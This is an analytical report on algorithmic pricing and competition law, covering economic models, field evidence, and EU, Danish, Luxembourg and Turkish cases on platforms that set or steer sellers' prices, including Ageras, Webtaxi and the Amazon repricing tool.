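The average price is the same in every column. If the developer added 5 to both of its recommended prices, each seller would earn 108 more as long as both used the software. But a seller who refused the software would earn 136 more, by undercutting its rival's higher price. The software would then be worth less to each seller, and the developer would have to lower its fee.

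The developer instead widens the gap between quiet and busy prices. This doesn't help a seller who refuses the software, because they can't tell quiet days from busy ones and respond only to the rival's average price. A single owner of both shops would choose the same gap of 20. Of the 150 that buyers lose in the table, 111 comes from better information and 39 from having one designer. Harrington finds that a common designer does more harm when the two products are more alike, because strong competition would otherwise keep prices close to cost on busy days too.

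*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which reports laboratory experiments on who adopts pricing software, points out that a firm can profit by refusing the software and undercutting the firms that use it. Research that takes adoption for granted may therefore overestimate the danger of collusion.

In Harrington's first model, a firm that buys the software must use its prices. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets firms reject each recommendation. Firms are then tempted to charge less than the software recommends when demand is strong and more when it is weak. The developer deters this by threatening to withdraw the service, and still has no reason to raise the average price. Prices respond more sharply to demand when more firms use the software and when demand changes more often. The paper discloses that Harrington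 had worked for a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company, and that nobody connected with the litigation funded the study.

The conclusion about average prices depends on the developer's aim. A developer that maximises its clients' combined profit has a strong incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, accepts that a developer may sometimes have an incentive to do this even without its clients' knowledge. Harrington (2024) also proposes a way to tell from prices whether firms coordinated their decision to adopt the tool. The average price that users charge should rise with the number of users if the firms coordinated, but not if each decided independently.

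### Petrol stations and rented flats

Field evidence on pricing software from outside suppliers comes mainly from German petrol stations. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the main study, which they worked on, as the first empirical analysis of what happens when many firms adopt algorithmic pricing software. Based on trade publications, they date the software's wide availability in the German market to 2017. As described earlier, margins rose where two neighbouring stations both adopted the software.

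In a submission to a Canadian consultation on algorithmic pricing, Marty and Warin (2025) put the increase in margins at around 5%. The margin is only a small part of what drivers pay, so if a station keeps 10 cents a litre, a 5% increase adds half a cent to the price.

The petrol results don't fit Harrington's theory well. Under the theory, if stations adopted the software independently, their average price should not depend on whether a nearby rival had also adopted it. The stations may have coordinated their adoption, but it is at least as likely that their software reacted to rivals' prices as well as to demand, which the theory doesn't account for. In that case, the petrol study partly measures the effect of fast price-matching, and we can't tell from it how much of the price increase came from sharing a supplier.

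The evidence on American rents is weaker than the publicity suggests. According to Marty and Warin, lawsuits allege that RealPage's software, which many competing landlords used, raised rents by 5% or more. That would be at least $75 a month on a $1,500 rent, but the figure is only an allegation. Harrington and Ortner cite a 2024 study of apartment rents by Calder-Wang and Kim that found both procompetitive and anticompetitive effects. A mixed result is plausible, since software that follows demand more closely should lower rents in weak markets and raise them in strong ones.

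The two markets also differ in how easily people can override the software. Petrol prices often change several times a day, so stations more or less have to automate them. Harrington and Ortner point out that rents change much less often, so landlords have time to reject a recommendation.

A marketplace platform earns its money differently from these suppliers. Harrington's model excludes fees tied to clients' profits, because a developer with a stake in competing firms' profits could act as a cartel manager. A platform's commission gives it a similar stake, so it may want a higher average price when a developer paid by licence fee would not. The platform also usually offers its pricing tool for free, so it doesn't have to keep the software's price attractive to each seller.

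A platform also has more power than an outside software supplier over sellers who ignore its advice, because it can show their offers to fewer buyers, while the supplier can withdraw its software. The platform has data on searches and sales across the whole marketplace, while RealPage had to collect private data from competing landlords. But a platform can lose buyers to other websites, while a company that sells software to petrol stations has no direct relationship with drivers.

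These differences make it risky to apply the petrol figures to Airbnb or Amazon. A platform can measure the effect more directly by changing its recommendations for some groups of competing sellers but not others, as Airbnb did in its small test of higher suggested prices.

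## European law: when a platform's price advice becomes an agreement

Under European law, a platform that tells competing sellers what to charge can become party to an illegal agreement, even if the sellers never contact one another. The leading case concerns Eturas, which ran a Lithuanian travel-booking system and capped the discounts travel agencies gave online. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that courts may presume an agency took part if it knew about the cap and did nothing to oppose it. Denmark's competition authority later applied this reasoning to Ageras, a platform that showed accountants an estimated market price and put them at a disadvantage if they bid below it.

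### The Eturas discount cap

Lithuanian travel agencies paid Eturas for a licence to sell package holidays on their own websites through its booking system. The licence gave Eturas no right to change the agencies' prices. On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a notice through the system's internal mailbox. The administrator wrote that, in view of the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes", the system would cut any discount above 3% to 3% from 2 pm that day.

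A customer who would have paid €960 for a €1,000 holiday at the old discount now paid €970. Agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer a discount of more than 3%. In 2012 Lithuania's Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law, but it did not fine the agency that had reported the cap. The fines totalled 5 million litas, or about €1.4 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, which also reproduces the European court's judgment.

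The other agencies appealed, arguing that Eturas had acted alone. Some said they had never read the notice because the system brought them so little business. The Lithuanian court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies knew about the cap and had accepted it.

The European court held that it was not enough to show that the administrator had sent the notice to prove that an agency had read it. A national court may presume that the agency read it if other objective and consistent evidence supports that conclusion, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show otherwise, for instance by proving that it opened the notice only later.

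If an agency did know about the notice, a court may presume that it joined a concerted practice. The agency can rebut this by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or regularly gave discounts above 3%. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough to count as public distancing. The agency didn't have to write to every competitor, because it had no way of knowing who else had received the notice.

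The Lithuanian court then held that only the agencies that knew about the cap and did not oppose it had taken part (Lawrance and Linsner, *Eturas*, 2017). The authority lacked sufficient grounds for its findings against agencies that had objected or whose knowledge it could not prove. Some agencies had admitted knowing about the cap, so the case gives little guidance on how an authority could prove knowledge without an admission. Agencies also seem to benefit from not reading their messages, although Lawrance and Linsner warn that deliberately ignoring them might not protect an agency from liability.

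### How Ageras discouraged low bids

Ageras ran a Danish website where small businesses could get offers from accountants and bookkeepers. A customer described a job, usually with a budget, and Ageras posted it for the accountants on its platform. The first three to reserve a place could bid, and each had 30 minutes to do so. Accountants paid a monthly subscription and, if they won, a fee that was normally 30% of their bid.

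The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Ageras* (2020) reports that in March 2018 Ageras began comparing each bid with an "estimated market price", which its staff calculated from earlier bids, the details of the job and what they knew of the customer's budget. If a bid was below the estimate, a pop-up showed the accountant the estimate and offered buttons to adjust the price or send the bid anyway. The pop-up appeared again if the accountant raised the bid but stayed below the estimate. An accountant who sent the low bid anyway and won had to pay 30% of the estimate instead of 30% of the bid.

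The table shows the effect on a job with an estimate of 3,000 kroner, about €400.

| Winning bid | Fee at 30% of the bid | Fee Ageras charged | What the accountant kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 2,450 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 2,500 | 750 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 100 |

An accountant who cut a bid by 100 kroner gave up 70 if the bid stayed above the estimate, because the fee fell too, and the full 100 if the bid was already below it. Suppose a job cost an accountant 1,400 kroner in time and expenses. With an ordinary 30% fee, the accountant could bid as little as 2,000 without making a loss. Under the new fee, that minimum rose to 2,300. The fee therefore discouraged the cheapest bids even if no accountant considered what the others would charge.

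Ageras also put a "minimum quote" in some job descriptions, where every accountant on the platform could see it before bidding. In one example, the owner of a new company wanted the cheapest possible offer for its annual accounts and had a budget of at most 4,000 kroner. The description gave a minimum quote of 3,000, and the three bids were 3,000, 3,100 and 3,100. In another, the minimum quote was 3,700 and the bids were 2,000, 3,600 and 3,700, so accountants could bid below it. Ageras told the authority that it had included the minimum quotes by mistake.

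Ageras had one legitimate reason to want a minimum fee. One accountant offered to work for 10 kroner or less in 12 of 21 bids under the new system, and a 30% fee on such a bid would have brought Ageras 3 kroner at most. But a fixed minimum fee would have dealt with token bids without telling anyone the market price. Internal documents also showed a broader aim. In a presentation that the authority found during its inspection, Ageras staff had written "Minimum fee on cases in order to push the prizez up". They had also discussed how to help expensive accountants and "raise the cheapest partners". Ageras later reported to its board that its fee income had grown since the change.

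An accountancy firm complained to the authority on 13 March 2018, six days after the date the authority gives for the start of the infringement. The firm pointed out that customers used the site because they expected accountants to compete for the job. Another accountant asked Ageras, "Why am I not allowed to compete on price?"

### Ageras's defence and the fine

On 30 June 2020, the Danish Competition Council, which decides cases the authority has investigated, ruled that Ageras and the accountants had taken part in an agreement and concerted practice that broke both Danish law and Article 101. The authority counted 57 accountants as participants because each had discussed the estimate with Ageras, seen the pop-up, or bid on a job with a minimum quote. It took action only against Ageras, which had designed the system and contacted individual accountants about it, according to the authority's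 English summary, *Danish Competition Council*.

Ageras argued that its platform was a poor setting for coordination because three accountants who bid on one job might never bid against each other again, so they could not take turns winning or punish anyone who undercut. The authority replied that, unlike in an ordinary bidding cartel, the accountants didn't need to organise anything, because Ageras had a relationship with all of them and set the terms on which they competed.

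Ageras also argued that its case differed from Eturas, where the notice had followed a vote and referred to the agencies' own wishes. Its pop-up was a private message that appeared only after a low bid and did not mention the other accountants. The authority answered that the European court had not required earlier contact among the sellers. It reasoned that the accountants knew, or should have known, that competitors who bid too low would see the same pop-up, and that they accepted the system by continuing to bid without objecting.

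This goes some way beyond Eturas. The travel agencies in that case received a notice about what would happen to everyone's discounts, while an accountant who saw the Ageras pop-up learned only one estimate for one job. The authority noted that Ageras staff had told accountants the measure was meant to help mid-priced and more expensive firms, which could suggest that those firms had asked for it. But it found evidence of staff saying this only twice. The case is stronger on the minimum quotes, since every accountant who opened the job description saw the same figure and could assume that the others had seen it too.

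The authority also sorted the bids by their distance from the estimate, in bands two percentage points wide. Far more fell within 1% of the estimate than in any other band. *When AI is too smart*, by the competition lawyers Nissen and Brøchner, treats this as proof that the system had an effect. It probably did, although some bids would have matched the estimate anyway if both Ageras and the accountants favoured round numbers.

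The clustering does not show how far prices rose. Ageras argued that its estimate had lowered some bids, pointing to jobs where one accountant bid near the estimate and the other two bid more. The minimum quotes could have had this effect, because accountants saw them before bidding. The argument is less convincing for the pop-up, which appeared only to accountants who had already bid below the estimate. It could not have lowered their bids on that job, though it might have affected later ones.

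The authority did not need to settle this point. European law treats some practices, including price-fixing among competitors, as restrictions "by object": they are so likely to do harm that an authority need not prove their effects. The Council put Ageras's practice in this category and ruled that it did not qualify for an exemption.

Danish authorities then sought a criminal fine. Statsadvokaten for Særlig Økonomisk og International Kriminalitet's *Bødeforelæg* (2021), a penalty notice from the state prosecutor for serious economic crime, offered to close the case without a trial if Ageras admitted the infringement and paid 1,275,000 kroner (about €171,000). Ageras signed on 9 July 2021, and the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Digital platform pays a fine of DKK 1.275.000* (2021) confirms the settlement. The fine was about 5% of the company's 2018 revenue, for conduct that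 lasted less than four months. Because Ageras settled, no criminal court ruled on the authority's view that accountants accept a price signal by continuing to bid.

### Fixed repair prices and minimum cleaning fees

Denmark's case against Autobutler was simpler. Car owners used the website to get quotes from garages, and in January 2021 a car owner complained after receiving ten identical offers. The Danish competition authority raided the company and obtained a database of every bid made over more than ten years. It found that Autobutler had agreed fixed prices with several hundred garages for at least nine services, including oil changes and brake work, at various times between March 2016 and October 2021 (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, *The Danish Competition Council*, 2023).

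Each garage had made its agreement with Autobutler, not with the other garages. The authority still treated the arrangement as a restriction of competition between the garages, because it set the prices they offered to the same customers. Garages could choose whether to join, but this did not change the authority's conclusion, because those that joined gave up competing with each other on price.

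Brøchner, Krabbe and Nissen report in *Fixing prices doesn't fix competition* that the fixed prices may have led some garages to charge less and reduced transaction costs. The Council rejected the efficiency defence because the arrangement had raised prices in other cases. Autobutler settled in court in 2024 and agreed to pay a fine of 7 million kroner (about €940,000), according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Autobutler has accepted to pay a fine of DKK 7 million* (2024).

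The cleaning platform Hilfr went further than Ageras. It advertised a minimum hourly fee for self-employed cleaners, and its website blocked any lower rate. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Commitment decision on the use of a minimum hourly fee* (2020) concluded that Hilfr and the cleaners had entered into a concerted practice, but the case closed with Hilfr's binding commitments to remove the minimum and let these cleaners set their own rates. On the same day, the authority accepted similar commitments from a rival, Happy Helper, in a second *Commitment decision on the use of a minimum hourly fee* (2020).

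The authority considered the cleaners separate businesses, and therefore covered by competition law, partly because the platforms did not bear the financial risk of their work. Hilfr also had a second group of cleaners, whose minimum was set by a collective agreement with a trade union and for whom it promised to take on an employer's legal and financial responsibilities. According to *Hilfr and other platforms for cleaning in private homes*, a new agreement in 2024 made all of Hilfr's cleaners employees. The same minimum can therefore be an unlawful price floor for self-employed cleaners and an ordinary wage floor for employees.

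### What turned advice into an infringement

These platforms left sellers with different amounts of freedom.

| Platform | What it told sellers | What happened if a seller wanted to charge less | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eturas | Online discounts would be capped at 3% | The agency had to take extra technical steps | Agencies that knew and did not object took part |
| Ageras | An estimated market price or minimum quote | Ageras still charged 30% of the estimate | Infringement and fine |
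| Autobutler | A fixed price for each service | Garages that joined had agreed not to | Infringement and fine |
| Hilfr | A minimum hourly fee | The website blocked the lower rate | Binding commitments |

A platform can break the law even if its prices are not compulsory. Travel agencies could get round the cap, and accountants could press the green button. But in each case the platform did more than offer information. Eturas changed its software, Ageras charged a higher percentage on low bids, Autobutler made agreements with garages, and Hilfr blocked low rates. The Danish decision on Ageras relied on the combination of the price signals and the fee, so it doesn't show that an estimated market price would be illegal on its own.

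The sellers also had reason to think that their competitors faced the same restriction. A seller who follows the platform's advice without knowing this is making its own pricing decision, so the European court asked whether each agency knew about the notice. The platform can hardly claim ignorance of a system it designed. It can also be liable without selling the service in question, a principle that Lawrance and Linsner trace to *AC-Treuhand*, a 2015 judgment against a consultancy that had helped other companies run a cartel.

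If competing sellers agree on a price, the agreement restricts competition even when some of them would otherwise have charged more. Whether the price goes up or down therefore matters less in law than it does to buyers, but it is still relevant as evidence. Ageras intervened only when a bid was low, and its own documents showed why, so it was hard to present the pop-up as neutral market information.

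By these standards, Airbnb's ordinary price recommendations look fairly safe. Each host gets a figure for their own home and can ignore it, and the company often encourages hosts to charge less. The risk would increase if Airbnb charged hosts a higher fee or ranked them lower in search results for pricing below the recommendation, or if it told them that the tool would stop their neighbours from undercutting them.

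Amazon's matching rules are harder to fit into this case law. Amazon offers the rule, but the seller chooses it, and neither of them tells the other sellers what to charge. A court would have to infer an agreement from the fact that many sellers use the same option, which goes well beyond Eturas. In some of its cases on such tools, the Turkish authority accepted commitments instead of making a final ruling.

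### Webtaxi and the four conditions for an exemption

A price-fixing arrangement can still be lawful if it meets the four conditions of the efficiency defence. The company has to prove all four, and authorities rarely accept the defence for price-fixing. Luxembourg's competition council accepted it in 2018 for Webtaxi, a taxi-booking service whose algorithm set the fare for every driver.

Webtaxi started in June 2015 under the name ProCab. Taxi operators paid a monthly fee to join, and the service sent each customer the nearest available taxi. At first it recommended only a maximum fare, and drivers and customers could agree on less. From February 2017 the algorithm set a binding fare based on distance, expected travel time and traffic. A rival taxi operator had complained in January 2016, and the council issued its decision on 7 June 2018. Elvinger Hoss' *Competition law exemption for Webtaxi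 pricing algorithm* (2018) gives these dates, and Lexxion's *Webtaxi* sets out the council's reasoning.

The council accepted that competing taxi operators had agreed to fix fares, which is a restriction by object. On the first condition, which requires real benefits, it found that sending the nearest taxi reduced empty journeys and pollution, and that the service helped operators match the number of taxis to demand. Customers could also book at any hour from a larger group of drivers.

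Under the second condition, consumers must get a fair share of the benefits. Customers waited less, and the binding fare could not exceed the amount on the taxi's meter. They also knew the fare in advance, and the driver bore the cost if the taxi got stuck in traffic. The council expected the algorithm to make journeys cheaper as well, partly because the price per kilometre fell on longer trips. Even with the cap, however, customers may have paid more than they would have if Webtaxi's drivers had competed on price.

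The third condition is that the restriction must be indispensable. The councillor who had investigated the case accepted the earlier maximum fare but did not consider the binding fare indispensable. The council disagreed, reasoning that without a binding fare customers would have to negotiate with drivers and might choose a cheaper taxi further away. That would undo the benefits of sending the nearest taxi and could make the whole service unworkable.

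Suppose the nearest taxi is 1 km away and would charge €20, while another is 5 km away and would charge €18. A customer who chose the cheaper taxi would save €2 and cause 4 km of extra empty driving. The council was right that some of this would happen if fares varied. But the more distant driver has to pay for those 4 km, and so has a reason to charge more for the pick-up. The customer can judge whether saving €2 is worth the longer wait. The main effects that neither of them would consider are the extra traffic and pollution.

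In its reply, the council also treats negotiation as the only alternative. Webtaxi could have let each driver choose a tariff, calculated the fare before the journey, and shown the customer the few nearest taxis with their prices. Customers would still have known the fare in advance without haggling. A simpler alternative was to keep the recommended maximum under which the service had already operated for about 20 months. The investigator's objection seems stronger than the council's answer, at least without evidence that the earlier system worked badly.

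The last condition is that enough competition must remain. About 26% of Luxembourg's taxis had joined Webtaxi, leaving the other 74% as alternatives for customers who could hail a taxi or call another company. But if most of those taxis wait at the airport or the station, a customer at home would have fewer real alternatives than the percentage suggests.

Other platforms should be careful about relying on this decision. The council applied only Luxembourg law because it considered that the local taxi business did not affect trade between EU countries. Lexxion describes the decision as the council's first exemption for an agreement between competitors. The decision also depended on the fact that each taxi's meter separately limited the fare, a feature few platforms have.

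A marketplace would probably find the indispensability condition the hardest to meet. To defend a binding price, a platform would have to explain why adjustable prices, which worked nearly as well in the car-rental experiment, could not produce most of the same benefits. A taxi service has a better argument than a holiday-rental site, because its customers want a car within minutes and have little time to compare offers.

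### Current cases and the 2026 guidelines on dominance

The cases so far concern small national platforms, but authorities are now looking at larger businesses. The European Commission has opened cartel inquiries into algorithmic pricing without disclosing which companies are involved. In March 2026 the United Kingdom's competition authority opened an inquiry into hotel chains and a data provider. British law has a ban on anticompetitive agreements closely modelled on Article 101. Opening an inquiry does not mean an authority has found an infringement.

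A data provider raises a different question from Ageras because it may never suggest a price. In Eturas, the European court repeated the rule that competitors must decide independently how to act and must not reveal their plans to each other, directly or indirectly. Last month's average room rate across a city reveals little about any one hotel's plans, but a named rival's rates for next weekend could reveal a great deal, especially if the rival has not yet published them. Whether the hotels broke the law would therefore depend on details such as how recent the data were and whether the data identified individual competitors.

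The Commission has also drawn attention to the other legal route, the ban on abuse of dominance. On 3 September 2026 it adopted its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover cases where dominant firms exclude competitors. They include a passage on collective dominance, where several independent firms act together on a market and have enough power to behave largely independently of their competitors and customers. Collective dominance can arise from tacit collusion alone.

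The Commission admits that it and other authorities have rarely used the law in this way, but it writes in a footnote that "the increasing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance". Firms usually find it easier to coordinate when they have similar costs and market shares, but according to the guidelines, algorithms supplied by online platforms or other companies "may facilitate tacit coordination even in markets characterised by asymmetries".

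The Commission looks at four factors, which fit the earlier example of shops selling the same shoe on Amazon quite well.

| What the Commission looks for | How it could apply to the shoe sellers |
|---|---|
| The firms can reach a common understanding | Each chooses a rule that matches the lowest price |
| They can see whether the others are following it | All the offers appear on one product page |
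| A firm that undercuts expects a response | The others match its price within 15 minutes |
| Outsiders cannot disrupt the arrangement | Other shops cannot easily start selling the shoe |

The first three factors could be easy to establish where a few sellers use matching rules. The Commission needs to prove only that the sellers have a credible way to punish a price cut, not that they have ever done so. The last factor is harder to establish, because any shop that stocks the shoes may be able to list them on Amazon. Collective dominance is more plausible if the brand allows only a few shops to sell there.

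Much would also depend on how the Commission defined the market. If the market included only one shoe model on Amazon, the sellers might control every sale. If it included all running shoes, in shops and online, the same sellers would have a tiny share, and Amazon shoppers unhappy with the price could buy a different shoe.

Even a finding of collective dominance would not make the sellers' high prices illegal, because the Commission would still have to prove an abuse. It could do so by showing, for example, that the sellers used their pricing software to drive out a shop that refused to match their prices. The Commission notes that its approach to dominance is also relevant to excessive-pricing cases. Such cases could address tacit collusion more directly, but an authority would have to decide what price was too high.

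The guidelines set out the Commission's approach and do not bind the courts. The Commission also recognises in them that contracts can create collective dominance between firms at different levels of a supply chain, which could in principle include a platform and its sellers. It would have to show that the platform and sellers act on the market as a single group, and the ordinary terms that every seller accepts when opening an account would hardly be enough. It is simpler to act against a platform that is dominant on its own, as Germany's competition authority did over Amazon's price controls.

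## The Turkish cases on marketplace repricing tools

In the European cases, the platform chose the price or pushed sellers towards one. The Turkish Competition Authority faced a harder question because it investigated three marketplaces whose sellers chose their own repricing rules. In 2024, Trendyol and Hepsiburada promised to stop offering a rule that matched the Buy Box price. Amazon made no such promise and was cleared in April 2025, although it was withdrawing its tool from Türkiye anyway.

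### How the investigation began

In 2023 the authority was looking into whether Hepsiburada treated some sellers worse than others and whether its contracts stopped sellers from offering better terms elsewhere. It dropped both allegations but became interested in the company's pricing tool. On 19 October 2023 the Competition Board, which decides the authority's cases, opened a full investigation. The Board knew from public sources that Trendyol and Amazon offered similar tools, so it investigated those companies too, according to Paksoy's *Turkish Competition Law Newsletter* (2026).

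The question was whether the tools broke Article 4 of the Turkish competition act, which bans anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices much as Article 101 does in the European Union. Amazon introduced its tool in April 2020, and Trendyol followed at the end of 2021. Hepsiburada launched its own in June 2023, about four months before the case began, starting with a pilot for 50 sellers.

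Like Hepsiburada's tool, Trendyol's let sellers price below, match or price above the Buy Box price. Sellers who chose to price below or above it also set the size of the gap. Those who chose to match it only had to enter the lowest price they would accept (Özdemir, 2025, *Automatic Pricing Mechanisms in Competition Law*).

### Why matching could make prices rigid

The authority worried that if many sellers used the tools, especially the matching rule, they would become less likely to charge different prices and prices would become rigid. It said this could happen as more sellers joined, but did not find that it had already happened.

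Suppose ten shops sell the same running shoe and all use pricing rules that match the Buy Box price of 3,000 lira. None of these rules triggers a change, so the price stays the same until someone changes it manually, and a shop has little to gain from a cut that the other nine will match.

Matching can also raise a price, because the Buy Box does not always go to the cheapest seller. A shop with slow delivery might charge 2,900 lira while a faster rival holds the Buy Box at 3,000. When the slow shop turns on the matching rule, its price rises by 100 lira, and buyers who were willing to wait lose the cheaper offer.

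Each seller had a contract only with the marketplace. According to Özdemir, the Board reasoned that many such contracts could together restrict competition between the sellers, even if the sellers never consciously agreed to do so. But it did not consider the tools a clear and serious infringement in themselves. Sellers didn't have to use them, and the Buy Box depended on more than price. The Board also accepted that the tools saved time for sellers with many products, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Competition & Trade Quarterly* (2025).

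### What Trendyol and Hepsiburada promised

On 3 October 2024 the Board closed both investigations by making the companies' commitments binding. The main sources for the terms are the Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation concerning DSM Grup Danışmanlık İletişim ve Satış Ticaret AŞ(Trendyol) concluded* (2024) and *D-Market Elektronik Hizmetler ve Ticaret AŞ (Hepsiburada) Hakkında Yürütülen Soruşturma Sonuçlandı* (2024). The second is a notice in Turkish and is fuller than its English version. The authority did not give a separate reason for each commitment, so the last column shows the most likely one.

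| Commitment | Company | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option to match the Buy Box price | Both | Sellers settling on one price |
| Allow no gap of 0% or 0 lira | Both | Matching through the other two options |
| Neither require sellers to use the tool nor offer incentives that amount to the same | Both | The marketplace spreading one pricing method to everybody |
| Ignore use of the tool when awarding the Buy Box | Both | Sellers joining because they would otherwise lose sales |
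| Keep other sellers' use of the tool confidential | Both | Sellers knowing that rivals will answer a price cut |
| Allow no rules aimed at particular sellers | Trendyol | Sellers punishing or sparing a chosen rival |
| Train staff in competition law and explain the tool to sellers | Trendyol | Accidental misuse |
| Report to the authority | Both | Breaches going unnoticed |

The Buy Box commitment keeps the tool optional in practice. If using the tool improved a shop's Buy Box score, a shop without it would lose most of its sales to a rival with the same price and delivery speed until it started using the tool too.

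The confidentiality commitment gives only limited protection, because a shop can cut its price, watch how rivals' prices change on the product page and work out which of them use repricing software.

If sellers could aim a rule at a named rival, they could undercut a persistent discounter every time until it gave up. Two sellers with a secret agreement could also set their software to undercut everyone except each other. The Board later considered a British case, Trod/GBE, in which two sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry it out. Hepsiburada's published commitments do not include a ban on targeting, possibly because its tool never allowed targeting.

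Trendyol must report for three years, but its other commitments last as long as it offers the tool. Hepsiburada must report every year. Its notice gives no end date, but the law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer says the period is three years. If the reports stop after three years, the authority could lose its regular source of information just as the tools become popular enough to cause the problem it feared.

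The commitments cover only the marketplaces' own tools. A seller could still match the Buy Box price by hand, or with independent software if the marketplace allows it.

### When a small gap amounts to matching

The authority gave a gap of zero as an example of what the companies must not allow, but its notices set no minimum gap. If a seller could stay one kuruş (0.01 lira) below the Buy Box price, it would respond to a rival's cut from 3,000 to 2,800 lira by charging 2,799.99. The rival would probably lose the Buy Box altogether, so it would have even less reason to cut its price than if the seller had matched the cut.

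The rules differ more when two sellers both try to stay below the Buy Box price, because each keeps undercutting the other. The table assumes they start at 3,000 lira, take turns changing their prices every 15 minutes and stop at a minimum of 2,400 lira.

| Gap each seller chooses | Price changes before they reach 2,400 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 lira | 60,000 | 625 days |
| 1 lira | 600 | just over 6 days |
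| 1% | 23 | just under 6 hours |

With a gap of one kuruş, the price would barely move for months, so the rule would have nearly the same effect as matching. A gap of 1% would lead to a price war. The ban on matching therefore needs a minimum gap to be effective. The commitments give the authority grounds to insist on one, because they require that the remaining options not produce the same result as matching. But if the minimum gap is wide, sellers who expect a price war may set higher minimum prices or look for software that resets their prices.

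The option to stay above the Buy Box price can also work almost like price matching. A shop that stays one lira above follows the price up and down and never undercuts anyone. If price alone decided who won the Buy Box, a rival that cut its price would keep the Buy Box, and the rule would do little harm. But if the shop has faster delivery, it may take the Buy Box back despite charging one lira more.

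Paksoy reports that the authority's economists thought matching a rival's price was materially riskier than staying above or below it. That seems right when the gap between the prices is a few per cent, but not when it is only a few kuruş.

### Why the Board cleared Amazon

Amazon joined the talks about commitments but withdrew, arguing that its tool was optional and good for competition. It also told the authority that it would close the tool in Türkiye, first giving a date of 10 February 2025 and later 11 April. The Board continued with the case because closing the tool did not excuse past conduct and Amazon had not promised to keep it closed.

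The officials who investigated Amazon recommended a fine, according to Gide's *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey*. But on 18 April 2025 the Board unanimously found no infringement.

The Board considered whether Amazon had acted as the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Paksoy lists four things that an authority would have to prove:

- a seller shared its pricing strategy with Amazon, expecting Amazon to pass it to another seller
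- Amazon passed it on
- the second seller knew the circumstances in which the first had shared it
- the second seller used it to set its own prices.

Gürkaynak and colleagues count five conditions in the test and trace them to a 2012 British judgment involving the supermarket chain Tesco. The test suits cases where retailers share their plans through a common supplier. It is much less suitable for a matching rule, which uses prices that everyone can see. When a shop tells Amazon to match the Buy Box price, Amazon has no need to tell anyone else. Every shop on the page could give the same instruction without meeting even the first condition.

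The Board also considered Denmark's case against Ageras. That case might have failed this test too, because Ageras worked out its own estimates instead of passing on the accountants' pricing plans. An authority that relied only on the four conditions could therefore miss a platform that coordinates its sellers directly.

The Turkish Competition Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives five reasons for clearing the tool. Sellers did not have to use it, and the authority found no agreement or concerted practice among them. Each seller could largely customise its rules and choose how long they lasted. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn.

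The lack of any agreement is the strongest reason, since Article 4 requires one. The customisation argument is weaker for the matching rule than for the other rules, because sellers who match the same Buy Box price charge the same price unless one of them reaches its limit. Voluntary use is also weak evidence, because the garages in the Autobutler case had joined by choice too, although they had agreed to a fixed price.

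### Low use and the price analysis

The Board also found that few sellers used Amazon's tool, and that they did not use the matching rule widely enough to make prices rigid. Süsoy Uygun, Acar and colleagues (2026) report this in *Rekabet Hukuku Bülteni*, but it is not among the five reasons in the authority's summary.

If the Board cleared the tool for its design alone, the tool would be lawful however popular it became, but if the small number of sellers using it was also essential, it could become unlawful as more sellers adopted it, even if Amazon and its existing users changed nothing. The authority wrote that the tool did not restrict competition "at this stage", which suggests that use matters. Paksoy advises marketplaces to keep track of how many sellers choose to match.

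The authority's economists studied prices for seven products and 67 sellers on Amazon between January and May 2024. Prices differed between sellers and changed often, and the economists could not confirm any coordination. But they warned that sellers had used the tool too rarely and irregularly for firm conclusions.

The sample averages about ten sellers per product. If a random tenth of sellers had used the tool, only about two of the seven products would have had more than one user. The study therefore provides little evidence of what happens when several sellers' rules react to each other. Turkish consumer prices were also rising by more than 60% a year at the time, so sellers would have had to change their prices often even if they were not competing hard. The differences between sellers' prices are better evidence than the frequency of price changes, because widespread matching would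 have removed those differences.

The economists confirmed that the matching rule made prices more equal when sellers used it. They expected the risk of coordination to grow as more sellers adopted it. The authority's technology department had reached a similar view at the start of the case.

Another of Amazon's rules could also raise prices. It let a seller match the lowest price found outside Amazon, whether that price was higher or lower than the seller's own. If a shop charged 2,800 lira on Amazon and the lowest outside price was 3,000, the rule would raise the shop's price to 3,000. Amazon's customers would lose the better offer even though no other seller on Amazon had changed its price. A seller that wanted only to match lower prices would have to set its maximum price carefully.

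Amazon also argued that its market share, about 6%, was too small for the conduct to matter. The Board rejected this defence because the alleged conduct was close to price-fixing, which Turkish law bans even for small firms.

### Fixed rules and learning software as a legal test

Gürkaynak and colleagues report that the economists considered Amazon's tool less risky than machine learning because it did not analyse rivals' prices in depth and the sellers' programs did not learn from one another. But that difference is a poor predictor of the effect on prices.

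In the experiment on dashboard design, sellers who saw a recommendation to match reached a price 41% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. This is between the levels that Hickok's learning algorithms reached with and without useful information about demand. The two markets were too different for an exact comparison, but simple rules can raise prices by a similar amount. Resetting, which raised prices in small Amazon markets, doesn't require learning either.

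Fixed rules even have an advantage for sellers who want to avoid a price war, because a rival that cuts its price a few times and sees the same response each time soon knows what to expect. Software that is still experimenting with prices may respond differently every time.

The distinction is more useful for deciding how to investigate a tool. An authority can work out what a fixed rule will do by reading it, but it may have to test learning software in many situations. Learning tools may also draw on private data from several competing sellers, which raises a separate legal problem. Paksoy lists such data pools among the features that could turn a lawful tool into an infringement. An authority should check for them separately, because learning tools need not pool private data and fixed-rule tools could use it too.

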